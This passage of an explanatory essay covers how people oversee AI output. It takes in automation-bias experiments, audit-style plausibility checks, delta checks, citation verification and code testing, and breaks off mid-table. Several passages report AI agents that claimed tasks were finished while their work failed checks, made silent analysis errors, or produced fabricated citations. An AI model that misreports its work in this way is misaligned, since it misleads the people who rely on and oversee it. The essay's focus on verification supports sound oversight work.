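*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolates automation bias by keeping the error the same and changing only who supposedly made it. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, which deserved 8 points, so the suggested mark was too low. Others saw one right answer, which deserved 2, so it was too high. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grader. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

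The study measured each teacher's error as the distance between their mark and the correct one. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would be three points off. When the suggestion was too harsh, the average error was 1.38 points if teachers thought a colleague had made it and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between teachers and regions, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error with the colleague label. When the suggestion was too generous, the average error was 1.81 points with the AI label and 1.93 with the colleague label, and the difference was not significant.

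This is good evidence that the AI label can weaken teachers' corrections, but the label was the smaller part of the problem. Teachers in every group were still well over a point from the correct mark on average, even though the answers had already been checked for them. In real marking, teachers have no list of checked answers, and that uncertainty could make them rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

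The label's effect on harsh marks was statistically significant only among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their technological skills highly. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that technologically confident teachers are the worst overseers.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. But teachers on average rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even when the mark was harsh, which would make this an odd form of deference. They also rated ability only after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying those choices.

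### Effort, attitudes and the kind of error

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) set a task that closely resembles the invoice check. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Beside each table was a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the workers had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. They scored each worker on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

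Workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with a spelling error, such as confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In one table, the suggestion was technically correct, but only 21% of workers accepted it, because seeing why it was correct required understanding two ways of accounting for emissions. A reviewer's hit rate on easy errors is a poor guide to their hit rate on hard ones. In the invoice process, a misread digit is easy to catch, while a new roof in the wrong cost category is hard.

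Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. As a result, they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Signal detection theory predicts this, because when flagging an error takes more effort, the best strategy is to require stronger evidence before flagging. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra typing and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared in the full statistical model. In a real process with few errors, the same reluctance would prevent many false alarms but let some of the rare errors through.

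Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. They may have had a lower threshold for rejecting suggestions rather than a better ability to spot errors. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so anyone inclined to reject them had an advantage. At an error rate of 2%, the same inclination could flag far more correct suggestions than wrong ones, so this result is not a good reason for companies to hire sceptics.

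Two other manipulations had no meaningful effect. The researchers offered some workers a bonus of only £0.75 for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. They also made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, which did not change how workers treated the rest. Three correct suggestions evidently did not make workers complacent, although months of correct suggestions might.

### Evidence the reviewer never sees

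A reviewer who sees the outcomes should be able to discover that a system is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

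The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between 70% and 20%. Their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right answer was now zero. The physicians answered 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47.2 for the other.

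The AI's labels also affected which evidence the physicians collected. To find out that a drug is useless, a physician has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. The drug seems to work unless the physician also notices that four or five of the six or seven untreated patients recovered. Similarly, if the employee opens only the invoices that the system marks as uncertain, she will never discover that it also misreads some that it marks as certain.

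The experiments do not show that physicians trust AI more than other sources. No group received the same labels from a human expert, and the same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public who received labels with no mention of AI. The physicians also had no medical history and no information about whether anyone had validated the system, and many may have assumed that somebody had. Attitudes to AI made no significant difference, unlike in the study by Beck and colleagues.

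### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard breast imaging scale, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
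|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience protected the radiologists only partly. But the experiment compared different mammograms and had no round without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the errors they would have made anyway.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, their median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 with AI and 0.47 without).

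However, the readers did not simply follow the tool. Their false alarm rate also fell, from 79% to 61%, for the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked as suspicious. They flagged fewer cases in both groups, which suggests that working with the tool made them less inclined to flag cases in general. Practice may also have contributed, because the round with AI always came second.

Experience may matter more when the AI raises a false alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked brain scans for bulging blood vessels. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 23% of cases as unremarkable, down from 63%. The share stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. The study had only three readers at each experience level, so this result is suggestive at best.

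### Experts also ignore good advice

Anyone who gives any weight to a useful AI system will do worse on the cases it gets wrong and better on the rest. Doing worse on those cases therefore does not prove that people trust the system too much. To judge whether they give it the right weight, researchers have to look at all the cases together.

Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its advice moved their estimates towards its own but did not improve their average accuracy. The advice improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

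To explain this, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to their own reading and to the AI's evidence. An ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1 and add them on a logarithmic scale. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. For example, if a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease and the AI provides separate evidence that multiplies the odds of disease by ten, the estimate should rise to 71%. With these weights, it rises only to about 35%.

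The radiologists made a second mistake that partly works in the opposite direction. They treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. When two readers rely on the same ambiguous shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Likewise, if a smudge on an invoice looks like a zero to both the system and the employee, her agreement adds little evidence that the number is right.

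Other trials also show experts getting less from AI than it could offer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The review also describes a clear success in a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. A team that distrusted every AI suggestion would have lost much of that gain.

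A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of every entry lowers her criterion but doesn't improve her sensitivity. If the invoice employee lowered her criterion enough to catch 95% of errors, with her sensitivity (d') still at 2.17, she would catch 19 of the 20 instead of 14, but she would also flag 294 correct entries instead of 49. If better evidence raised her d' to 3, she could catch 18 errors with the same 49 false flags.

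## Testing whether a result is plausible

For a number or a table, a reviewer can often get better evidence in a few minutes by working out roughly what the answer should be. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before opening the result, write down what it should roughly be, using sources that do not depend on the AI system.
2. Decide how large a difference would need explaining.
3. Compare the result with the expectation.
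4. If the difference is too large, find its cause in the underlying records.
5. Record the expectation, the difference, the cause and the decision.

The expectation comes first because someone who has already seen the answer can easily find reasons to have expected it.

### One week's cost report

Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices this week, and last year's bank payments averaged £420 per invoice. The employee expects a total of 1,000 × £420 = £420,000. She takes the number of invoices from the inbox and the average from the bank, because an average from earlier AI reports would include any errors in those reports.

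The total normally varies by up to 5% from week to week, so she will accept any figure between £399,000 and £441,000. The AI system's total is £511,080. That is £91,080, or 21.7%, above the midpoint of £420,000, and more than four times the difference she allows.

The table has 1,000 rows, so extra rows do not explain the gap. She sorts the rows by amount and finds a £92,000 charge from a supplier of cleaning products at the top, which makes up 18% of the week's spending. The original invoice is for £920.00, and the system lost the decimal point. When she corrects the row, the total falls to £420,000.

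She should check that a correction accounts for enough of the gap before she stops looking. If the reported total had been £560,000, the same correction would have left £468,920, still outside her range. She should also check the supplier's other invoices, because the same layout may have caused the same misreading. Her record needs only a few lines, but it should include where the £420 came from so that next week's reviewer can update the figure.

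### What auditors add

Auditors call this kind of comparison an analytical procedure. *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), an auditing standard from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, requires them to decide whether the method suits the item, evaluate the data behind their expectation, make the expectation precise enough to reveal an error that matters, and set the difference they will accept without investigating. They can base the expectation on earlier periods, budgets, industry figures or non-financial facts. For example, an auditor who knows the number of employees and their fixed rates of pay can estimate the year's payroll very accurately.

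The main weakness of the employee's check is its imprecision. Suppose the finance manager needs to know about any error above £5,000. The total can differ from the expectation by £21,000 in an ordinary week, so the employee cannot detect a £5,000 error from it. The standard suggests that analytical procedures may work better on individual sections of a business than on the whole. If 50 of the invoices are for transport and their total is normally within 10% of £21,000, a difference of more than £2,100 would stand out.

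Under the FRC text, the acceptable difference also shrinks as the risk of a serious error rises. When auditors find a larger difference, they must ask managers about it, obtain evidence for the answer and carry out other procedures as necessary. *Analytical Procedures*, from the Kenyan accountants' institute ICPAK, warns that people may explain a trend in general terms and investigate no further. A colleague or the AI system could give "It was a busy week" as the explanation for £511,080, but the number of invoices would contradict it.

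The IAASB, the international board that writes the standard, is revising it. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until December 15, 2026. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the draft in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The draft would cap the acceptable difference at performance materiality, an amount auditors set below the size of error that would matter to readers of the accounts, to leave room for errors they do not find.

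### An error too small for the total

If the system instead reads the £920 invoice as £290, the total falls by £630, or 0.15%, and passes easily. Lowering the threshold to £600 would not help, because the check would then flag many ordinary weeks. Much larger errors can pass too. If the true total is £400,000 and a misreading adds £40,000, the employee sees £440,000 and accepts it.

She therefore needs to test individual rows. For significant risks, auditors who do not rely on a company's own controls must likewise test individual items, because analytical procedures alone are not enough. The AUASB notes that the draft keeps this rule.

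A random sample is good for estimating how many errors there are, but it is unlikely to include a particular one. If 20 rows are wrong, opening 140 invoices instead of 50 raises the chance of finding at least one error from 65% to 95%. If only the £290 row is wrong, a sample of 140 has a 14% chance of including it. She can improve on this by opening all the largest invoices and sampling from the rest.

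She should also sample in both directions. If she picks rows from the table and opens the matching invoices, she can find misread amounts but not invoices the system left out. To find those, she has to pick invoices and look for their rows.

### Comparing each result with the previous one

Clinical laboratories have a check that works on single results. In a delta check, they compare a patient's result with the same patient's previous one. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed the method in 1974 to find samples attributed to the wrong patient, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. The usual formula is:

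D = (current result − previous result) / previous result × 100%

If the cleaning supplier usually bills £920, a reading of £290 is 68% below the usual amount. The weekly total hid this error, but comparing the reading with the supplier's last bill makes it obvious.

Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, derived change limits from a year of inpatients' results at a Barcelona hospital. For each test, they calculated the percentage difference between consecutive results from the same patient and set the limits so that 5% of the differences fell below the lower limit and 5% above the upper one. The limits were −19% and +22% for potassium, but only ±4% for sodium.

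They then applied the limits to 43 reports that the laboratory had already found to be wrong, 31 because intravenous fluid had contaminated the sample and 12 because the sample had the wrong label. Potassium alone caught 64% of the errors it could be tested on. Glucose caught 21 of the contaminated samples but only three of the mislabelled ones. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, caught 15 of the contaminated samples and ten of the mislabelled ones. Together the tests caught all 43 errors.

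That result is less impressive than it sounds, because each limit flags about 10% of results by design. If five tests varied independently, 41% of ordinary reports would have at least one result flagged. The laboratory had also found all 43 errors by its usual checks, so the experiment cannot show how many errors both the limits and those checks miss.

A delta check also needs an earlier result. Depending on the test, between 37% and 54% of the results in Barcelona had none, and neither does a new supplier's first invoice. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, from the Croatian society for laboratory medicine, advises laboratories to use the check for tests that doctors order often and whose results vary much less within one person than between people. By the same reasoning, the check suits a cleaning contractor's regular invoices better than a builder's.

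As with the invoices, most flags are false alarms when errors are rare. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* reports that about one blood sample in 1,000 comes from someone other than the patient named on the label, and describes this figure as an underestimate. The potassium limits caught half of the mislabelled samples in Barcelona. In 100,000 samples with 100 such mix-ups, they would catch about 50 and also flag nearly 10,000 correctly labelled samples.

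Small errors that affect every result can go unnoticed when results are checked one by one. If a faulty machine raises every creatinine result by 15%, a typical patient's result stays within the Barcelona limits of −25% and +40%. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* describes how to catch such errors by tracking the share of results that fail the check. In its simulation, an alarm went off when this share exceeded its control limits at least three times in a row. The employee could likewise notice that far more suppliers than usual seem to have raised their prices this week, perhaps because the system has started adding tax twice.

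Software can do much of this comparison. The review *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes a simulation in which researchers altered half the samples and tested how well a statistical model and laboratory experts could identify the altered ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.79 and the best expert 0.73. In the invoice process, a spreadsheet can calculate D for all 1,000 rows, leaving the employee more time to investigate the unusual ones.

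### Reconciling with an outside total

Some totals should match exactly, not just come close to an estimate. In a reconciliation, a reviewer compares a result with a total from a separate source and explains every difference. The employee can add up the table's rows for the cleaning supplier and compare the sum with the supplier's monthly statement. Once she allows for invoices still in the post, the difference should be zero, so a £630 error is easy to see.

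The exact size of a gap can also help identify the cause of an error. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, since (10a + b) − (10b + a) = 9(a − b). The £630 gap is 9 × £70, which fits £920 being misread as £290. Moving the decimal point two places to the right adds 99 times the original amount, so the £91,080 gap, which is 99 × £920, fits £920 becoming £92,000. These are only hints, because one in nine whole-number gaps is a multiple of nine by chance.

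The outside total must be independent, so the AI system should not also enter the suppliers' statements. Even then, the totals can match when two errors cancel out or when costs are in the wrong categories.

| Entry | Expected total | Supplier's previous bills | Supplier's statement | Random sample of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £920 read as £92,000 | Catches it | Catch it | Catches it | Catches it only if she opens that invoice |
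| £920 read as £290 | Misses it | Catch it if the bills are steady | Catches it | Catches it only if she opens that invoice |
| £920 invoice left out | Misses it, though a row count would not | Catch it only if she expects a bill each week | Catches it | Misses it |
| Roof repair in the wrong category | Misses it | Usually miss it | Misses it | Catches it only if she opens that invoice and can judge the category |
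| Genuine £92,000 invoice | False alarm | False alarm if the bills are usually small | No alarm | No alarm |

### Units and orders of magnitude

Engineers use two quick checks that require the formula, the units and a rough idea of each quantity, but no past results or outside total. A unit check follows the units through the calculation. Multiplying three lengths in metres gives cubic metres, so a volume given in square metres must be wrong. An order-of-magnitude check uses rounded inputs to see whether the answer is about the right size. If an AI-written report puts the capacity of a tank measuring 2 by 3 by 1.5 metres at 90,000 litres, a reviewer can calculate that the tank holds 9 cubic metres, or 9,000 litres, so the reported figure is ten times too high.

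Checking a result's units and rough size does not catch errors that leave the units correct and the size believable. For example, the kinetic energy of an object is ½mv². If the AI system leaves out the ½, the answer is still in joules and is twice the correct value. An engineer who has estimated the energy only to within a factor of ten will not notice the error.

A design can also fail in ways that no single number reveals. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested AI agents on computer-aided design. In 22 of 156 single attempts, the agent produced a valid solid shape and reported that it had finished, but the shape failed at least one check of its content.

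### Known answers and simpler calculations

Reviewers can also test the process on inputs whose right answer they know. The most useful are often boundary cases, which lie at the edge of a rule. The employee could submit one invoice for £100 and one refund of £100. If the report shows £200 instead of zero, the system is adding refunds. Other boundary cases include an invoice dated at midnight on Sunday, one in euros and a week with no invoices. Passing these tests shows that the process handles those rules correctly, but it may still misread a smudged invoice.

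Some researchers test AI-written code on data with known answers. One respondent in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* created two small data files for which the answers were easy to work out and ran the code on them. Another used a smaller dataset with a known regression result.

A simple calculation can provide the expected value for checking a complicated result. If an AI system forecasts next year's costs with 40 variables, the employee can compare the forecast with this year's costs plus inflation. The two can differ, and the complicated forecast is only useful if they sometimes do. But if the forecast is 30% higher, someone should be able to name the assumptions that explain the gap, such as a second warehouse. If nobody can, the employee has a good reason not to approve the forecast. If the two figures agree, that is weaker evidence for the forecast when both calculations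 use the same data.

### How analysts and researchers check AI analyses

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professional analysts check analyses by an AI assistant. The researchers distinguished checking the procedure (what the AI did) from checking the data (whether the numbers make sense). The analysts started with the procedure in 41 of 52 cases. They often turned to the data once something looked wrong.

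Each approach can miss what the other finds. In the cost report, checking the procedure could reveal that the system adds refunds to the total, but it would not reveal the lost decimal point, which is an error in the data. Someone checking the data would probably notice a cleaning bill of £92,000 but might not notice that a few small refunds have the wrong sign.

In a study by Gu and colleagues, several analysts checked the AI's results against general knowledge. One thought 2,800 flights in a day seemed too many and investigated. Another wanted to see whether a column of percentages added up to 100. But one analyst used the AI's explanation and code, along with the original data, to work out what the result should look like. That expectation was wrong, and the analyst accepted an incorrect result because it matched. Gu and colleagues recommend several kinds of quick checks, since a result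 can follow a reasonable pattern even when there is a problem in the data. Their study was qualitative and used a 2023 assistant, so it cannot show which kind of check catches the most errors today.

Researchers who use AI to write code more often report running the code than checking its results. Among 506 accounts of AI use in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 53% mentioned running the code and 23% mentioned inspecting its output. Only 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with a benchmark, such as a published result or an earlier version of the analysis, and 1.2% mentioned checking the mathematics by hand. Code can run without errors and still produce a wrong result, so running it is weak evidence that the result is right. Respondents may have done checks they did not mention. Their confidence in evaluating the output was unrelated to the checks they described. It was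 more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task alone.

In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists using Claude Science, an AI research tool, on their own images of tissue. All ten checked its work by looking at images, and all said that an explanation and the code would not be enough for them to trust a result they could not see. They also relied on what they knew about their samples. One scientist knew that the antibody for a particular marker had not worked, and so could explain the tool's warnings about that marker.

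Getting the right view was sometimes slow. Four of the scientists opened their data in a separate image viewer, and one did not have a working view until 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Hugie and colleagues did not assess whether the analyses were correct, so the study doesn't show how often the scientists judged results correctly. The delays do suggest that the invoice process would improve if every row linked to its original invoice, so that the employee could open it with one click.

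### True but surprising, wrong but ordinary

An implausible result may be true. Suppose the system misreads an invoice by tens of thousands of pounds in one week out of 200, while the company makes a genuine purchase of that size, such as a new roof, in one week out of 50. If a week's total is £91,000 higher than expected, a genuine purchase is four times as likely as a misreading. The gap is a good reason to check the invoice, but not enough to justify changing the number, because a process that automatically discarded surprising amounts would also remove genuine purchases from the accounts.

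Illness and treatment constantly change hospital patients' blood test results, so a large change isn't necessarily an error. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro cite limits of about 16% for changes in glucose, derived from normal biological variation. Their own limits, derived from hospital patients, were −37% and +68%. The narrower limits would flag many genuine changes in these patients as possible errors.

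AI systems produce many results that are plausible but false. *Fail Loudly* (2026) counted silent errors by agents on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. An agent that repeatedly checked its own work still made silent errors on 405 tasks, and one with additional checks during the analysis made them on 289, or 27%. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives the examples of an agent dividing by the wrong total and an agent relying on an outdated description of what a column means. If a finance manager asks for the average cost per order and the agent divides £420,000 by 1,000 invoices instead of 950 orders, it reports £420 instead of £442. Both numbers look reasonable, so only someone who checks how the average is defined will find the error.

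The reviewer's expectation can be wrong too. Hugie and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The experts gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when those estimates matched their own initial errors. The employee could make the same mistake if she hasn't heard that suppliers raised their prices by 10% this month. She would still expect £420,000 and would approve a report that reached that total by leaving out £42,000 of invoices.

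## Checking text, sources, code and reports of completed work

The employee who reviews the weekly cost report can check its total against an estimate of £420,000, but she cannot check a paragraph that way. She may also have to approve the report's written commentary, the code behind it and, if an agent did the work, the agent's account of what it did. For each of these she needs a check that would give a different result if the output were wrong, and rereading a well-written paragraph is seldom such a check.

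### Reading text claim by claim

Suppose the AI system adds a recommendation to the report: "Cleaning costs rose 12% this year because wages rose across the industry, as the trade association's 2026 survey found. We can change supplier at 30 days' notice." These two sentences contain at least four claims:

- cleaning costs rose 12%;
- higher wages caused the rise;
- the survey found this;
- the contract allows 30 days' notice.

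Any of them can be false while the others are true. The employee should list them separately, because after confirming the 12% against bank payments she may feel she has checked the whole sentence.

Next she ranks the claims by what would happen if they were wrong. If costs really rose 11%, nobody would act differently. If the contract requires 90 days' notice, the company could pay two cleaning firms for two months, so she opens the contract first. The chance of an error matters too. A 5% chance of a £9,000 mistake is an expected loss of £450, while a 20% chance of a £50 mistake is £10.

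When a claim cites a source, she needs to check that the source exists, that the author, title and date are right, and that it supports the claim. The trade association may well have published a survey in 2026 in which its members only expected wages to rise. That would not show that wages did rise, let alone that they explain this company's bills.

### Sources that do not exist or do not fit

A defence lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a New York trademark case, cited 60 cases in one brief, and 14 of them did not exist, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The lawyer said he found cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself, and he filed more false ones after the court ordered him to explain the first. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against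 his client, who lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Looking up each case in a legal database would have exposed all 14 fakes. Looking up just ten of the 60 at random would have given him a 95% chance of finding at least one. The judge held that citing cases he had not read would have been enough to break the rules, though she did not object to lawyers using AI. In an earlier dispute over invented judgments, a court likewise held in its *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that lawyers may use AI but have a "gatekeeping role" to ensure their filings are accurate.

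Deloitte's Australian firm had a similar problem in 2025 with a report for the government on the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces welfare recipients' obligations. A journalist listed the suspect references in an enquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Two were to books that their supposed author, the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, said did not exist. Another gave a false title to a real article by Terry Carney. According to the journalist, Deloitte had cited Carney to support a point about modular system design, although his article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

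The errors came from completing citations with AI, a task that sounds harmless. In a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte explained that near the end of the project its staff gave AI tools the full source list and the draft citations to complete in the right style. They also had an AI tool shorten the summary of a court case. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed reviewing AI output against the source materials. They reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, and maintained that the corrections did not change its findings.

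Formatting should not change which works a report cites. If the staff had compared the finished references with their original source list, they would have noticed any title not on it. Somebody would have had to open Carney's article to find the problem with its argument.

Both times, people used AI on a nearly finished text. Some of the New York lawyer's fake cases may have entered the text during the AI reviews, if his account of the internet search is right. Reviewers should therefore check sources after the last AI edit, however minor that edit sounds.

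### Lateral reading

Many false claims cite no source. In October 2025 West Midlands Police sent a report about fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds. According to the report, the club had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026) recounts in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee told police inspectors the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The group had advised keeping the fans out eight days before the police sent the report, so the false claim cannot have caused that advice, but the group planned to use the report to reconsider the question.

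The sentence looks plausible because both clubs exist and the date is specific. Studying it closely might not reveal that it was false, but checking either club's list of results would have done so in a minute. Professional fact-checkers routinely leave a document to find out what other sources report, a practice called lateral reading. When the Home Affairs Committee presented its findings on the case to the House of Commons, it called the lack of any cross-check "extraordinary" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

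The other sources must be independent of the text and of one another. If five websites have copied the same AI-written article, they count as one source. The best source is usually someone with first-hand knowledge. The police report also gave 5,000 as the number of officers at a 2024 match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they understood 5,000 to be the number deployed in Paris.

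According to another passage, Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river. The Dutch police described a single incident, in which people who apparently belonged to a pro-Palestinian group threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal. Official Dutch reports confirmed this. The force had already assessed those reports, so the right check here was to reread them.

Copilot was responsible for only some of the errors. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) attributes some of the key claims about Amsterdam to a Copilot query, while Cooke blamed confirmation bias within the force. People who expect trouble from a group may not question a report of it. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating several people, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.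 It had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

### What the text leaves out

A text can mislead even if every claim in it is true. The West Midlands force had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Yet in its evidence to the advisory group, the force concentrated on the danger from the visiting fans and said much less about the danger to them. The force also consulted the Dutch police but apparently not police in other countries where the club had played more recently. These seem to have been human omissions, but a reviewer can look for omissions in AI-written text in the same way.

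Before reading the text, a reviewer can list what a competent person would need to know to make the decision. For the cleaning contract, the employee might list the notice period, any exit fee, quotes from other firms and changes in the area to be cleaned. If the recommendation omits the second office that the company opened in June, the explanation about wages looks doubtful. She can also ask who would object to the recommendation and what evidence they would use.

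Reading the text around the cited passage also helps, since the exit fee may be in the clause after the notice clause. In research summaries, the missing part is often disagreement. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) warns that AI systems tend towards false consensus, so a reviewer should search specifically for work that reached the opposite conclusion.

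### Matching the effort to the tool and the task

Doing all of this for every sentence would take too long. Gogovi, who teaches the course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, tells students to check every reference that a general-purpose chatbot produces from memory because, he says, chatbots working this way get 30–50% of specific bibliographic details wrong. That figure comes from earlier research and may be too high for current systems, especially those that search the web. When a research tool extracts information from papers it has retrieved, he considers it enough for most research to check 25% of the results, spread across the different kinds.

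As with the invoices, checking a 25% sample can show whether a tool makes many errors but will probably miss any particular one, so it is safer to open every source the decision depends on and sample the rest. The AI system may also have misdescribed a retrieved document, so the reviewer still has to read the relevant passage.

Organisations can reduce the effort of checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people treat wrong answers from AI. People tended to rely less on wrong answers that came with sources, which make checking easier. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, although there is little evidence on this so far. For example, an employee who is told that a tool often gets notice periods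 wrong would at least know to check them in the contract.

### Testing code against its requirements

Code is easier to check than prose because a reviewer can run it, but she still has to choose which inputs to test. Requests for code often include an example input and its correct output, and many people stop testing once the code reproduces that output. This is weak evidence that the code is correct, because the AI system had the example when it wrote the code.

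Reviewers write better tests when they work from the requirements. For each requirement, the reviewer works out how code that breaks it would behave. She then picks an input for which that code and correct code would give different results, and writes down the correct result before running anything.

The tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) make good practice material. The researchers asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent, which wrote one function per task. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it passed the compulsory automatic checks despite a silent defect, and in two it failed those checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their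 own examples and put questions to the agent.

One task was to calculate what each member owed. Approved charges increased the total, refunds reduced it and cancelled charges did not affect it. The defective code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. A reviewer can expose this error by entering an approved charge of £50 and a refund of £50 for the same member. The total should be zero, but the defective code returns £50.

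Suppose she instead enters an approved charge of £50 and a cancelled charge of £50. Correct and defective code both return £50, so passing this test doesn't show whether the code handles refunds correctly, even though the test comes from a real requirement.

The table gives a revealing test for each of the six silent defects, with invented amounts and times.

| Requirement | Revealing test | Result with the defect | Tasks in which participants resolved it |
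|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds reduce a member's total | A £50 charge and a £50 refund | £50 instead of zero | 9 of 12 |
| Capital letters do not matter in tags | "HIIT" and "hiit" | Two tags instead of one | 6 of 12 |
| A member who joins a waitlist twice keeps the earlier request | The earlier request comes second in the data | The code keeps the later request | 5 of 11 |
| Each machine shows its latest reading | The latest reading comes second in the data | An outdated status | 4 of 12 |
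| A member can attend several classes | One member checks in to two classes | The second class list lacks the member | 3 of 12 |
| Back-to-back classes stay separate | Classes at 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 in one room | One class at 9:00–11:00 | 1 of 12 |

The hardest defect to find was a single symbol in the code, "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". It changes the result only when one class ends exactly when another begins, so a reviewer who tries a few ordinary timetables will miss it.

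### Where the reviewers lost the defect

Participants resolved the defect in 28 of the 71 usable tasks with silent defects (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues used messages, test runs and code edits to trace how far each participant got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What happened in the others |
|---|---|---|
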